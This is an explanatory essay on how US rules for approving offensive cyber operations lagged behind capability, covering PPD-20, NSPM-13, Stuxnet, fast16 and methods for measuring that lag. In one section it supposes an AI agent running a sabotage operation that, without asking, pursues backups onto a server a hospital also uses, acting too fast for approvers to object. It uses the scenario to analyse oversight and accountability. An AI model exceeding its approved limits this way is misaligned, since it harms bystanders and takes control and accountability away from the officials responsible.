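# How Long Rules for Cyber Operations Lagged Behind Capability, and What That Predicts for AI Agents

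## Who approves a cyber operation, and what the rules have to settle

A cyber operation uses computer networks to gather information, protect a system or damage one. US Cyber Command carries out most of the US military's cyber operations. The Defense Department set it up in 2010 at Fort Meade, Maryland, beside the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic spying service. A single four-star general has run both. By May 2018 Cyber Command's operating force had reached full strength, with more than 6,200 people in 133 teams, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a briefing paper for Congress.

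The rules for using that force took longer. In March 2012, about two years after Cyber Command opened, the Pentagon official Madelyn Creedon told a House subcommittee that the department was still reviewing its rules of engagement, the orders that tell forces when, against whom and how they may act without asking again. Officials expected to finish the cyber version soon, according to DefenceTalk's *DOD Develops Cyberspace Rules of Engagement* (2012). A government must also decide who may approve an operation, how much harm makes it a more serious matter, and who is responsible when nobody admits to it. The United States and its allies have spent decades on these three questions, and AI systems that act on their own now raise them again.

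### Spying, defence and attack

The most careful official definitions are in *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, a top-secret directive, known to officials as PPD-20, that the Obama administration issued in October 2012. It defines "cyber collection" as entering a computer or network without the owner's permission, mainly to gather intelligence, while trying to stay unnoticed. "Network defense" is what an owner does, or lets others do, to protect the owner's own system, and it never involves breaking into anyone else's.

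The remaining operations all aim at what the drafters called a cyber effect, meaning the manipulation, disruption or destruction of a system or the data on it. An operation is defensive if the United States causes such an effect on an outside network to stop an imminent or ongoing threat. Any other operation that uses computer networks to cause such an effect outside the government's own networks is offensive.

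So the line between defence and offence follows purpose rather than technique. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior officers of the US armed forces, put this bluntly in the 2018 edition of *Joint Publication 3-12*, their doctrine for cyberspace. They sort missions "based only on the intent or objective of the issuing authority", whatever the tools or the unit. (The Joint Chiefs have since updated the doctrine, but the 2018 edition was the publicly available one, as DefenseScoop noted in *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines expeditionary cyberspace operations* (2023).)

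Suppose an American team has spent a year inside the computers that schedule fuel deliveries for a foreign army. It got in through a flaw in the software. When the team reads the schedules to learn where the army is going, it is spying. If hackers route an attack on an American port through one of those computers and the team uses the same access to block the traffic there, that is a defensive operation. If the team later uses that access to freeze the schedules and keep the tankers parked while troops mass on an ally's border, the operation is offensive.

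The doctrine allows for this overlap. "Exploitation", the Joint Chiefs' term for everything done in foreign networks short of an attack, covers stealing information, holding on to access and placing tools for later use. *Cyber Operations in DOD Policy and Plans* (2015), a report for Congress by Catherine Theohary and Anne Harrington, describes attack and exploitation as at times indistinguishable. An attack becomes apparent once somebody loses the use of something, but until then the foreign army has no good way to tell whether the intruder in its network is spying or preparing an attack. American planners have the same problem. The Joint Chiefs classify their own missions by intent but tell planners to call an adversary's actions "malicious cyberspace activity", since the adversary's intent may be unknown.

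The overlap also creates a conflict inside the government. Freezing the schedules would probably reveal the flaw that let the team in, and the army would fix it. The government would lose a year's worth of intelligence access in exchange for stranding tankers for two days. The intelligence analysts and the regional commander will disagree about whether that is worthwhile, so somebody above both of them has to decide.

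### From the statute to the operator

Take the fuel case from the top. The commander wants the deliveries stopped for 48 hours. There is a crisis but no war.

Congress has given the Secretary of Defense, whom the current administration calls the Secretary of War, the power to conduct cyber operations "when appropriately authorized". The provision, in the U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, affirms that this power extends to operations short of hostilities. It also classes secret military cyber operations as traditional military activity, which exempts them from the procedure for covert action. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* explains that covert actions are operations abroad in which the government intends to hide the American role. A covert action needs a written finding by the president,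 whereas for secret military cyber operations the Secretary briefs the defence committees of Congress every quarter. Congress did not specify whose approval makes each kind of operation "appropriately authorized".

**Presidential directive.** The president fills that gap by directive. PPD-20 required the president's personal approval for any cyber operation reasonably likely to have "significant consequences", a term that covered loss of life, significant property damage, significant retaliation against the United States, and serious harm to its economy or foreign policy. The head of the department that wanted to carry out the operation judged that likelihood. A cautious secretary would send the fuel operation to the White House because a foreign army might well retaliate, but a bolder secretary might not.

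If the army rents its servers from a company in a neutral country, the effect also occurs in that country. PPD-20 required the United States to obtain that country's consent unless an exception applied, such as a military action the president had already approved. In an emergency, PPD-20 let the Secretary of Defense act before reaching the president, but only in self-defence against an imminent threat of death or lasting national damage, and only with a limited, non-lethal response.

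The Joint Chiefs were equally wary, writing in the 2013 edition of their doctrine that offensive operations needed "national level approval". The Federation of American Scientists' *Offensive Cyber Operations in US Military Doctrine* (2014) brought the passage to public notice. In 2018 President Trump replaced PPD-20 with another classified directive, National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which lets the president delegate approval power to lower officials. The law firm Wiley, in *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, describes NSPM-13 as delegating the defence secretary's legal powers so that Cyber Command could move quickly. The government has not published the threshold for presidential approval, so an outsider cannot tell whether the fuel operation would need it today.

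Once an operation is approved, it is carried out through a military order. This is usually an execute order, which the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs issues on the Secretary's instruction to carry out a presidential decision to begin operations. For a cyberattack, the order normally has to be quite exact. The Joint Chiefs distinguish between degrading a target, which they express as a percentage of its capacity; disrupting it, which means shutting it down completely between a set start and stop time; and destroying it. The commander's order would specify disruption, beginning at a given hour and ending 48 hours later.

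Standing orders cover most of the daily work of protecting the military's own networks, but the Joint Chiefs require a separate mission authority for action in foreign networks. That authority does not always require a new order. An Air Force instruction from March 2014 mentions a classified execute order of June 2013 that governs both offensive and defensive operations, and Theohary and Harrington took this as a hint that standing orders for offensive operations might exist.

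**Rules of engagement** set the limits within which the team may work without asking for further permission. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Standing Rules of Engagement/Standing Rules for the Use of Force* (2005) is the default set for all US forces, and the order for a particular mission can tighten it. If the scheduling software also handles fuel for hospital generators, for example, the rules may limit the team to actions likely to cause little or no harm to bystanders, so the planners must estimate that harm beforehand. They must also meet the law of war's separate proportionality requirement where it applies.

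**Operator.** The person at the keyboard is at the bottom of the chain and normally belongs to one of the "combat mission teams" that Cyber Command assigns to support other commanders. The operator decides how to carry out the operation, but the options are limited because a cyber tool works only under the conditions its developers expected, sometimes down to the software version on the target, and an overnight update can close the way in. The operator, or more likely the planners a week earlier, will also ask whether the team can undo the effect. In the Joint Chiefs' view, locking the schedules and unlocking them two days later carries less risk of retaliation than erasing them, and an effect that nobody can undo may need more coordination before it goes ahead. If something comes up that the order does not cover, the operator stops and asks.

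### Harm and responsibility

Each level of that chain depends on a judgement about harm. An escalation threshold is the level of harm at which people treat an act as more serious and permit a stronger response. Governments use the same kind of threshold to decide which official must approve an operation.

The newest public approval chain is in the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), an August memorandum in which President Trump allowed vetted American companies to run operations against foreign criminal groups under government control. One official from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security review every proposed operation and approve it in writing after consulting each other. They may not approve operations likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international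 law, which the memorandum calls "Critical Outcomes". A company must report immediately if it comes to believe an approved operation may have such an outcome.

The 2026 memorandum sends a much narrower range of operations to the president than PPD-20 did. Under the 2012 directive, an operation that injured nobody but seriously damaged relations with an ally would have gone to the president. Under the 2026 memorandum, the two officials could approve it themselves, so long as it stayed below a use of force. The comparison is rough, because PPD-20 covered the whole government's operations, including those against foreign states, while the 2026 memorandum covers only operations against criminals.

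The two legal terms come from the Charter of the United Nations, which generally forbids one state to use force against another. The Joint Chiefs accept that some cyber operations amount to a use of force, and they identify these by physical damage or the destruction of enemy systems.

An armed attack is the graver level, and it gives the victim a right of self-defence, including by force. The *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (2013), an unofficial guide that lawyers led by Michael Schmitt wrote for a NATO-affiliated centre, covers the two levels in separate rules. Freezing a delivery schedule for two days would be hard to call an armed attack. The case would be stronger if the operation made the depot's pumps overheat until the fuel burned, and governments disagree about many of the cases in between. The Department of Defense's *Law of War Chapter XVI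 Cyber Operations* (2015) repeats the Pentagon's position, from a 2011 report to Congress, that long-standing international norms apply in cyberspace too, though some may need clarifying.

These categories don't help the victim much unless it knows who carried out the operation. Deciding who did, and sometimes saying so publicly, is called attribution. When the foreign army finds its schedules frozen, its technicians may trace the intrusion only as far as a rented server in a third country. The Joint Chiefs consider the hardest part of attribution to be tying an action or an online identity to a named person, group or state with enough confidence to hold them accountable.

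Governments therefore need a rule for doubtful cases, and the two White House documents also differ on this. PPD-20 required agencies to make "all reasonable efforts" to identify the adversary and the target's owner and location. The 2026 memorandum requires officials to presume that a foreign criminal group is independent of any government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. This makes approval easier, but when the intelligence is thin, an American company may break into the systems of a group that works for a foreign state.

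### Software that chooses its own steps

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out many steps towards a goal with little or no human approval of each step. The same system is closer to an ordinary tool when a person confirms every command, and becomes more of an agent as fewer commands need confirmation.

Software that acts without a person at the controls is much older than this. The best-known example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that a Belarusian security firm discovered in June 2010 and that apparently targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Theohary and Harrington describe how it worked. It crossed into networks with no internet connection on USB drives, so its makers could not count on steering it once it was inside. It searched for one particular Siemens industrial control system and, when it found it, made the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich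 uranium, run much faster and then much slower than normal. This damaged their rotors while the plant's operators saw normal readings.

Stuxnet did all this unsupervised, but its developers had written the instructions in advance. An official with the code and a good engineer could have reviewed what it would do to a centrifuge before approving its release. Its spread was harder to foresee, and 16,000 of the first 38,000 computers it infected were outside Iran. Some malware also rewrites its own code to avoid detection, as the Joint Chiefs noted in 2018, but this doesn't change what it is programmed to do.

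Suppose an AI agent were given the fuel operation and told to keep the tankers parked for 48 hours. It would explore the network, pick a flaw and write a tool to exploit it. If the army's technicians restored the schedules from a backup, the agent would look for the backup, which might sit on a server that a hospital also uses. Nobody who approved the operation would have heard of that server, and a human operator would stop to ask. Stuxnet's approvers could examine a list of actions, but an agent's approvers sign off on a goal and some limits before the agent has chosen its actions, and it may then act too fast for anyone to object.

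President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in defence and intelligence in June 2026, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists among its aims that systems in the field be steerable and controllable and preserve clear lines of accountability. In the existing chain, control and accountability both depend heavily on the operator, who receives the order, knows its limits and can be asked afterwards what happened. If an agent takes over that job, someone else has to translate the order into limits the software will follow, and answer for it when the software breaks them.

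## How to measure the delay between a capability and its rules

Anyone who wants to use the cyber record to judge how late rules for AI agents may come has to work out how late the cyber rules were. The definition is simple:

lag = rule date − capability date

If a country could first attack networks in 2005 and wrote its rule in 2012, the lag is seven years. If the rule came first, the lag is negative. The result depends on the choice of dates. For American cyber operations, the available dates put the rule anywhere from more than fifteen years after the capability to a year or more before it.

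Each rule also has its own lag. A directive on who may approve an attack doesn't settle when an attack counts as a use of force, so the figures below cover only the lag in approval rules.

### Starting the clock

The earliest documented American starting point is 3 March 1997, when the Secretary of Defense delegated to the NSA the authority to develop techniques for "computer network attack". William Black, the NSA director's special assistant for information warfare, reported this to the agency's staff in *Thinking Out Loud About Cyberspace* (Black, 1997), an article in the spring issue of its internal journal *Cryptolog*. Black cites a Pentagon directive of December 1996 that had already defined such attacks as operations to disrupt, deny, degrade or destroy information in computers, or the computers themselves.

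Permission makes a convenient start date because an official gave it on a known day. But the delegation covered developing techniques, and Black mentions no authority to use them. Permission also doesn't show that any technique worked yet. Black noted that viruses, worms and logic bombs were publicly available and could be extremely destructive, so in a loose sense the capability was older than the permission. The article also forecast that networked computers would one day make decisions and act for people "under broad guidance from humans", but that forecast doesn't justify a 1997 start date for AI agents. A start date needs something that people could do, or at least had permission to try.

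Another possible starting point is the day a unit responsible for network attacks first existed. CBS News' *Bush Wants Cyber Warfare Rules* reports that the Pentagon's Joint Task Force-Computer Network Defense existed by December 1998. By early 2003, despite its name, its duties included attacking computer networks "at the direction of the president". The article doesn't show when the task force acquired that duty.

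First use would be a better start date for most purposes, because harm can begin then, but it is also the date a government tries hardest to hide. Route Fifty's *U.S. aims to make war on Iraq's networks* (2003) reports that in February 2003, weeks before the invasion of Iraq, an unnamed intelligence official said some attacks had already begun. The official then described overt operations meant to convince the Iraqis that resistance was futile. Those sound more like propaganda than sabotage, so they would be a weak basis for a start date.

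Public exposure is much easier to date. Stuxnet came to light in June 2010, though it was still unclear who was responsible. That October, the security expert Bruce Schneier, in *The Story Behind The Stuxnet Virus* (2010), called the account of an American or Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear plant "almost entirely speculation".

### How fast16 moved the start

A capability's start date moves earlier when somebody finds an older weapon. In February 2013 the security firm Symantec found a version of Stuxnet from 2005 (Arthur, 2013, *Symantec discovers 2005 US computer virus attack on Iran nuclear plants*). In April 2026 another security firm, SentinelOne, published *fast16* (2026), about a sabotage program of the same age that nobody had publicly described before.

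fast16 makes a computer get its sums wrong. Its main part is a driver, a piece of software that runs deep inside Windows, and it sits between the disk and the programs that people use. When a targeted program loads, the driver checks the code against 101 patterns and rewrites the parts that match, so that the program returns false results. fast16 also copies itself across the local network. An engineer who repeated a suspicious calculation on the next machine would probably get the same wrong answer.

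SentinelOne could not say for certain which programs the attackers were targeting. Symantec's follow-up, *Fast16* (2026), identified LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate crashes and explosions. The fast16 program interferes only with simulations of high explosives, and usually only after the simulated material passes 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium reaches that density only under the shock of an implosion bomb. The program then lowers output values such as pressure, so a sound bomb design could look like a failure.

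According to the files' timestamps, the developers compiled the three main components between 6 June and 30 August 2005. A developer can fake a timestamp, but these dates fit the software, since the driver doesn't run on Windows 7 or later.

The case for an American author is weaker. SentinelOne names no country, and its best clue is a list of driver names in a set of NSA tools that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked in April 2017. The list helped American operators recognise other spies' software, or friendly software, on a computer they had broken into. The advice beside fast16 was "Nothing to see here – carry on". So the NSA knew about the program and did not want its operators to bother with it, which fits an ally's tool as well as an American one. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) judged it "probably US in origin", while Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware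 Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests, Likely in Iran* did not choose between the United States, Israel and another ally.

The doubt over whether fast16 was American or Israeli moves the start of the American lag by only about three months. If it was Israeli, the lag starts with Stuxnet, whose control domains were registered in November 2005, according to Zero Day.

The age of fast16 could matter more. The one known sample contains tailored code for up to ten builds of the simulation software, which Symantec takes as a sign that the attackers had followed their targets' software changes over years. If so, they were probably at work well before the summer of 2005. But nobody has found an earlier version, and nobody outside the operation knows when fast16 first ran on a target's computer.

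The reports on fast16 disagree about how far it preceded Stuxnet, though they rely on much the same facts. SentinelOne gives at least five years, roughly the gap to Stuxnet's discovery in 2010. Symantec gives about two years, the gap to Stuxnet's first activity in Iran in 2007. Zero Day treats the two programs as contemporaries because both were in development in 2005.

### Stopping the clock

In July 2002 President George W. Bush signed National Security Presidential Directive 16 (NSPD-16), which ordered the government to write national guidance on when and how to attack enemy networks. The delay should not be measured to that date, because an order to write rules shows only that the government has noticed a gap, and it doesn't tell a commander whom to ask for approval. Richard Clarke, who had just resigned as the president's adviser on cyberspace security, said in early 2003 that the country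 had capabilities and organisations but not yet an elaborated "strategy, doctrine, procedures" (Washington Post report, reprinted by the Computer Crime Research Center, 2003). *Cyberspace and U.S. National Security*, Jeffrey Richelson's survey of government documents (2013), lists NSPD-16 as reportedly providing guidelines for offensive operations. It is easy to mistake the order for the rules in this way, which would put the first rules in 2002.

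A signed directive that tells officials who decides is a better endpoint for measuring the delay, and the best-known example is PPD-20 of October 2012. A statute is harder to undo, but Congress's provision on military cyber operations doesn't specify who must approve them. It can therefore mark the end of the delay for the military's legal power to act, but not for rules on approval.

The strictest endpoint for the delay is a settled rule, meaning a written rule in force that survives a change of government without being replaced. PPD-20 fails this test because President Trump replaced it in 2018. Measured from the 1997 delegation to the first settled rule, the delay had already lasted 21 years by then without ending.

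Here is what happens to a single rule, PPD-20, when only the start changes. The Stuxnet dates in the middle rows are Zero Day's.

| The clock starts when | Date | Lag to October 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| the NSA gets permission to develop attacks | March 1997 | 15 years 7 months |
| developers compile fast16 | August 2005 | 7 years 2 months |
| the president authorises Stuxnet | early 2006 | more than 6 years |
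| an agent installs Stuxnet in Iran | autumn 2007 | about 5 years |
| Stuxnet becomes public | June 2010 | 28 months |

All five figures are correct, but they measure different things. The fifteen-year figure measures how long the government had to prepare a rule after deciding it wanted the weapon. The six or seven years counted from 2005 and 2006 are the most relevant to harm, because American sabotage may have gone on for that long without this particular rule. The 28 months are counted from public exposure and would matter if embarrassment led to the rule, though the dates alone can't show that it did. A critic of the government will probably count from 1997 and a defender from 2010, so a lag quoted without its start and end dates is nearly useless.

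### Rules that outsiders could not see

The White House directive PPD-20 opens by cancelling an earlier directive on the subject, NSPD-38 of 7 July 2004. NSPD-38 was secret, but we know from PPD-20 that it had its own coordination and approval procedures, which PPD-20 replaced, and that it used the term "sensitive offensive cyber operations" for operations with significant consequences.

Measured to NSPD-38, the lag from the 1997 delegation falls from more than 15 years to a little over seven. The lag from fast16 is minus 13 months, because some kind of approval rule was already in force when the developers compiled it. That rule also came well over a year before the president authorised Stuxnet.

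Outsiders had little chance of measuring the delay correctly at the time. Richelson's April 2013 survey lists NSPD-38 under the same title as a public strategy for securing cyberspace, which makes it look like a document about defence. *Obama signs secret directive to help thwart cyberattacks* (Nakashima, 2012) revealed the existence of PPD-20 in November 2012, but the directive's text, including its footnotes, became public only through a leak to the Guardian, which Common Dreams (2013) covered the following June.

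There may have been older procedures still. In February 2003 an administration official promised that any operation against Iraq would go through "all the appropriate approval mechanisms", according to a Washington Post report that McCullagh (2003) sent to a mailing list in *Bush signed secret order in July 2002 on offensive "cyberwar"*. The national guidance did not exist yet, so the official must have meant something else, perhaps just the president's signature. PPD-20 also cites a May 2007 agreement between the Pentagon, the Justice Department and the intelligence agencies on network attack and exploitation, so the agencies evidently had some rules before 2012.

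Because some rules are secret, the true lag may be much shorter than the visible one. Which date should end the measurement depends on the question. A secret rule can bind the officials who receive it, so its signing date is the right one for asking whether they acted without any rules. The public and foreign governments can't hold anyone to a rule they have never seen, so for them the lag lasts until publication. NSPD-38 is hard to use even for the first question because its thresholds aren't public, and its procedure could have been demanding or nearly empty.

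Secrecy hides start dates too. The NSA released Black's article only in October 2012, 15 years after the delegation, and fast16 stayed out of public view for two decades. As documents and old software become public, the estimated dates of both the capability and its rules tend to move earlier. Counting fast16 lengthens the measured lag, while counting NSPD-38 shortens it by more than eight years, so we can't predict whether the next discovery will lengthen or shorten it.

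### Unfinished cases

A researcher measuring this delay in February 2003 would have started from March 1997, if anyone outside had known that date, and would have had no end date. A senior official told the Washington Post that the work begun under NSPD-16 would probably finish with another directive. The researcher could have recorded only "at least 5 years and 11 months". NSPD-38, presumably the directive in question, arrived 17 months later.

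When the rules for a capability are still unfinished, statisticians call the case censored. Leaving out censored cases makes the estimated delay too short, because the slowest rules are the most likely to be unfinished. Treating today as the end date has the same effect.

Take five invented technologies. Three got their rules after 2, 4 and 6 years. One has gone 12 years without a rule, and one is only 3 years old and has none either. The finished cases average 4 years, and none took longer than 6. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when patients are still alive at the end of a trial, keeps the other two in. At each date when a rule arrives, it asks what share of the cases still waiting at that point got one:

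- At 2 years, one of five gets a rule, which leaves 80% waiting.
- At 4 years, the youngest case has dropped out of the count, so one of three gets a rule. Two thirds of 80% is 53%.
- At 6 years, one of two does, which leaves 27%.

This estimate gives a new technology about a one in four chance of going more than six years without a rule, while the finished cases alone suggested that chance was zero. The method assumes that the open cases are as likely to get a rule as the others were at the same age. That is doubtful if a rule is missing because the people who would write it prefer not to have one.

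Rules for AI agents are a young, open case of this kind, and so far their lag can only be a minimum.

### Cases picked for being late

Cyber operations are often cited as an example of slow rules because their rules were slow, so they are a poor sample for estimating the typical delay. If nine out of ten technologies got rules after one year and the tenth after fifteen, the average delay would be 2.4 years, but a writer who chose the tenth because it was slow would report fifteen.

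People have long explained one case of late rules by comparing it to another. The 2003 Washington Post report mentioned that people often likened cyberwar planning to the first years of the atomic bomb, when thinking about nuclear war lagged behind the ability to wage it. Nobody seems to have compared it to blinding laser weapons, which governments agreed to ban in 1995, before any army had adopted them as a regular weapon. A fair reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecast takes its starting estimate, has to include technologies like that one, as well as those that got a rule so early and so quietly that hardly anyone remembers an argument.

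The cyber record has the same problem. Stuxnet is known because it spread beyond its target and crashed other computers. fast16 is known because thieves leaked an NSA list that mentioned it and somebody uploaded a copy of the malware to a public database in 2017, where it went unnoticed for two years. An operation that went through a clear approval process, succeeded and stayed hidden would not appear in the news or the databases, and nobody outside the government can say how many there were.

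## What was decided during Stuxnet, and without which rules

Stuxnet is a rare case in which outsiders can follow how a cyber operation was approved. Almost everything they know about the meetings comes from the New York Times reporter David Sanger, whose article *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2012) draws on 18 months of interviews with American, European and Israeli officials involved in the programme. None of them would let him use their names, and years later the US government had still not acknowledged the operation.

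Officials who talk anonymously about their own meetings have an interest in looking careful. A commentator on the legal blog Opinio Juris, in *President Obama*, suspected "self-serving leaks by top Obama aides". A criminal case gives the account some support. General James Cartwright, who helped to start the programme, pleaded guilty in October 2016 to lying to FBI agents who were investigating the leaks. The Justice Department's charge, *United States of America v. James E. Cartwright*, states that a number of the quotes and statements in Sanger's book contained classified information. Governments don't usually classify pure invention, so parts of the book are probably accurate. But the charge doesn't identify the passages, so any single scene below could be wrong. Cartwright also denied being the source of the story, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Retired US general charged with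 lying in Stuxnet leak case* (2016).

### From Bush's approval to Obama's

By 2006 Iran had resumed enriching uranium at Natanz, and President Bush had few good ways to stop it. European allies disagreed about sanctions. Vice President Dick Cheney and other hawks wanted Bush to consider a military strike, but the administration's reviews concluded that one would inflame the region and might not work. Cartwright then ran Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for many of the country's nuclear forces, and had set up a small cyber unit there. He and intelligence officials proposed sabotaging the centrifuges through the computers that controlled them. Bush was sceptical but authorised the effort, code-named Olympic Games. Hopes for it were modest, and one participant said it would "throw a little sand in the gears".

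Nobody could have reviewed the weapon at that point, because it did not exist yet. The first step was a beacon, a small program that mapped how the plant's computers ran the centrifuges and reported back to the NSA. After months of this, the NSA and Unit 8200, part of Israel's military, wrote the worm. The Americans involved Israel because it knew a lot about Natanz and because they hoped a close role in the sabotage would dissuade it from bombing the plant.

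The team then needed centrifuges to test the worm on. Libya had given up its nuclear programme in 2003 and handed over centrifuges of the same type as Iran's, and these were stored at a weapons laboratory in Tennessee. Officials borrowed some and spread the tests over several national laboratories, so that even trusted staff would not work out the purpose. After several false starts, the worm made the machines tear themselves apart. Towards the end of Bush's term, somebody laid out the rubble of a centrifuge on the conference table in the White House Situation Room, and the programme's leaders judged the worm ready for Natanz. Sanger doesn't identify who gave that go-ahead, which turned a spying operation into an attack.

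Iranian centrifuges began spinning out of control in 2008. The attacks were small, and no two were exactly alike. The Iranians could not work out the cause, and the planners had expected them to blame bad parts or incompetent staff.

The programme began on the military side, but at some stage Robert Gates, a former CIA director who became Bush's defence secretary, decided that it had to run as a covert action and moved it to the intelligence agencies, as Sanger told NPR's *Secrecy Stifles Debate On Black Operations* (2012). This is the clearest case in the story of an official applying an existing rule, the one that requires a written presidential finding. The move also brought in a few members of Congress. According to Sanger, the "Big Eight", the party leaders and senior committee members whom presidents brief on the most secret matters, knew about Olympic Games.

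In January 2009, days before Barack Obama's inauguration, Bush urged him to keep two secret programmes, Olympic Games and the drone strikes in Pakistan. Obama kept both. The architects of Olympic Games unfolded a giant diagram of the Iranian plant in the Situation Room, and every few weeks, certainly after any major attack, Obama heard the results and authorised the next step, which was sometimes a riskier strike than any before it. Sanger adds in a later book chapter, *Cyber, Drones, and Secrecy*, that lawyers were among those who came in to explain the operation, and that Obama asked whether the worm could hit a hospital or a school, or take out the local power grid.

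### The meeting in the summer of 2010

In the summer of 2010, soon after a new variant went into Natanz, the worm got out. CIA director Leon Panetta, his deputy Michael Morell, and Cartwright, by then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Obama and Vice President Joe Biden. They explained that an error in the code had let the worm onto an engineer's computer when it was connected to the centrifuges. When the engineer left the plant and went online, the worm did not detect that it was outside Natanz, and it began copying itself around the world.

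One of the briefers said, "We think there was a modification done by the Israelis," and that they did not know whether Americans had taken part in it. Biden was furious and said the Israelis "went too far".

Obama asked whether the code could do damage outside the plant. In Sanger's article the answers "came back in hedged terms", which would mean Obama accepted a risk that his experts could not measure. In an account of Sanger's interview with Michigan Public (2012), security officials assured the president that the code could not do such damage, which would mean he relied on their judgement.

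Obama asked, "Should we shut this thing down?" Officials could not tell him how much Iran had learned about the worm, but they showed him evidence that it was still doing damage. He said, "I don't think we have enough information," but ordered the attacks to continue in the meantime. He had told aides that if Olympic Games failed, sanctions and diplomacy would have no time to work, and Israel might bomb Iran and start a regional war.

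According to Sanger, a newer version of the worm then disabled nearly 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges that Iran had spinning. The date is doubtful, which matters because Sanger's order of events makes the decision look like a gamble that succeeded within weeks. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group that tracks nuclear programmes, reported in December 2010 that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, months before the meeting. D'Ascanio (2015), a teaching case on the law of war, reprints that report and extracts from Sanger's article but does not resolve the conflict. Iran may have lost about 1,000 centrifuges twice, but it seems more likely that someone misremembered the loss as coming after the president's decision.

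The cause of the escape is also less settled than the briefing suggested. The institute pointed out that Stuxnet had to spread to reach its target, since it depended on somebody carrying an infected drive to the right machine. If so, its spread to outside computers was a foreseeable result of the design, and the question about outside damage should have been asked when the operation was approved two or three years earlier.

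### Approval, lawyers and secrecy

The president's personal approval largely took the place of written rules. It made clear who was responsible and gave one person the chance to refuse each step. Officials refused, or at least dropped, some operations. A former intelligence official told Sanger that the government had considered "a lot more attacks than we have gone ahead with".

Richard Clarke, a former White House adviser on cyberspace security who had sat through many meetings on covert action, thought Stuxnet's code looked as if "a team of Washington lawyers" had governed it. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Richard Clarke on Who Was Behind the Stuxnet Attack*, he describes how the worm checked each computer for industrial control software, then for a Siemens system, then for a particular Siemens package, and finally for motors from one of two manufacturers. If any check failed, it did no damage.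 The worm also had an expiry date. Clarke had left the government years before and was inferring intent from the code, but Sanger's chapter confirms the expiry date and describes it as a precaution against collateral damage.

The target checks seem to have worked, since Sanger found no evidence that the strikes themselves did any collateral damage. The expiry date was less effective. Clarke guessed that many computers running pirated software had their clocks set years back, so the worm never reached its last day on them. Nothing in the code could stop other people from studying it, and five years after the escape, a security researcher told Sanger that other malware still contained elements of Stuxnet.

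Secrecy also served as a cruder substitute for a rule, by keeping the operation small and excluding most people who might have objected. The Opinio Juris commentator noticed that no one Sanger quotes seems to have asked whether the president had the constitutional power to attack Iran's nuclear plant without Congress. Secrecy also made it hard to set precedents. Obama repeatedly worried that any American admission would help other countries, terrorists or hackers justify their attacks. In *Cyber-Attacks and Secrecy*, the law professor Waxman (2012) expected international law on the subject to develop very slowly, because the victim of an attack has as much reason as the attacker to keep quiet.

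### Was case-by-case approval a rule?

One of Obama's aides told Sanger that officials did not want to draw up a "grand theory for a weapon whose possibilities they were still discovering". One could defend this as a strict policy, because no cyberattack on Iran went ahead without the president's approval. He heard from lawyers and intelligence officers before deciding, and reviewed the decision every few weeks. Obama also wanted to keep the weapon aimed narrowly at the nuclear programme and away from targets such as the electricity supply to hospitals. A general theory written in 2009 would have been based on one weapon and one target, and a written permission might have been looser than requiring the president to approve each attack.

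General Keith Alexander, who ran the NSA while it was attacking Natanz, described the military's position in much the same way. In April 2010, a few months before the escape, he answered written questions from the Senate, which was considering him as the first head of Cyber Command. *Advance Questions for Lieutenant General Keith Alexander, USA* (2010) records his answer that offensive cyber weapons would need specific lawful orders from the defence secretary and the president. He also described part of NSPD-38, the secret 2004 directive. If agencies disagreed about whether an attack was worth the intelligence they would lose, and the directive's process did not settle it, the dispute went up through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the defence secretary and two levels of National Security Council committees to the president. So the older procedure did set out how to resolve at least that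 kind of dispute.

The same document is also good evidence for the opposite reading, that the case-by-case approach put off the general questions. The senators asked whether there was a substantial mismatch between what the United States could do in cyberspace and its policies for doing it. Alexander replied that Obama's own review had highlighted the mismatch and that civilian leaders were working hard to resolve it. Asked next whether he might have to carry out activities "whose legality and rules have not been worked out", he wrote that law and policy were sufficient "given current operations". The two answers fit together only if approving operations one at a time was meant to cover the gap. (Strictly, he was describing Defense Department operations, and by Sanger's account Olympic Games had moved to the intelligence agencies.)

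The summer meeting is the best test of the two readings. A strict rule about who decides was in place, and everyone followed it. But a general rule could also have settled in advance whether, when a weapon gets loose, the operation stops until somebody finds out who changed it and how much harm it may do. Obama later set a standard of this kind for drones, under which officials needed "near certainty" that a strike would kill no civilians. The hedged answers about the worm would not have met a similar standard. Sanger's account mentions no such rule in 2010. Obama decided on the spot, and the prospect of an Israeli strike gave him a strong reason not to stop. Under a rule to stop, he could still have ordered the attacks to continue, but only as an exception.

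The White House did answer some general questions instead of postponing them all. Gates settled which body of law applied, and Obama's questions about hospitals set a rough limit on targets. The approach also suited a campaign whose focus, as one official told Sanger, was "overwhelmingly on one country". It would have strained a president with ten such campaigns to review.

### What later rules settled

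PPD-20, which Obama signed a little over two years after the meeting, required presidential approval for operations with significant consequences. This mostly put in writing what Bush and Obama had already been doing. Theohary and Harrington also credit the directive with managing the tension between the law that lets Cyber Command attack and the law that lets the NSA collect intelligence, the boundary that Gates had moved Olympic Games across.

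The directive's rule on foreign consent might also have applied to the worm's escape. A cyber effect, as the directive defines it, includes manipulating a system, so a worm lying dormant on thousands of computers in other countries would perhaps have counted as an effect there and required those countries' consent. But the drafters were probably thinking of effects that planners intended.

The military's rules of engagement took longer to settle. In a November report to Congress, the Department of Defense (2011) described rules for defending its own networks and rules for designated areas of hostilities. Neither set covered an attack on a country with which the United States was not at war. Four months later, the Pentagon's news service reported that officials still expected to finish the cyber rules soon.

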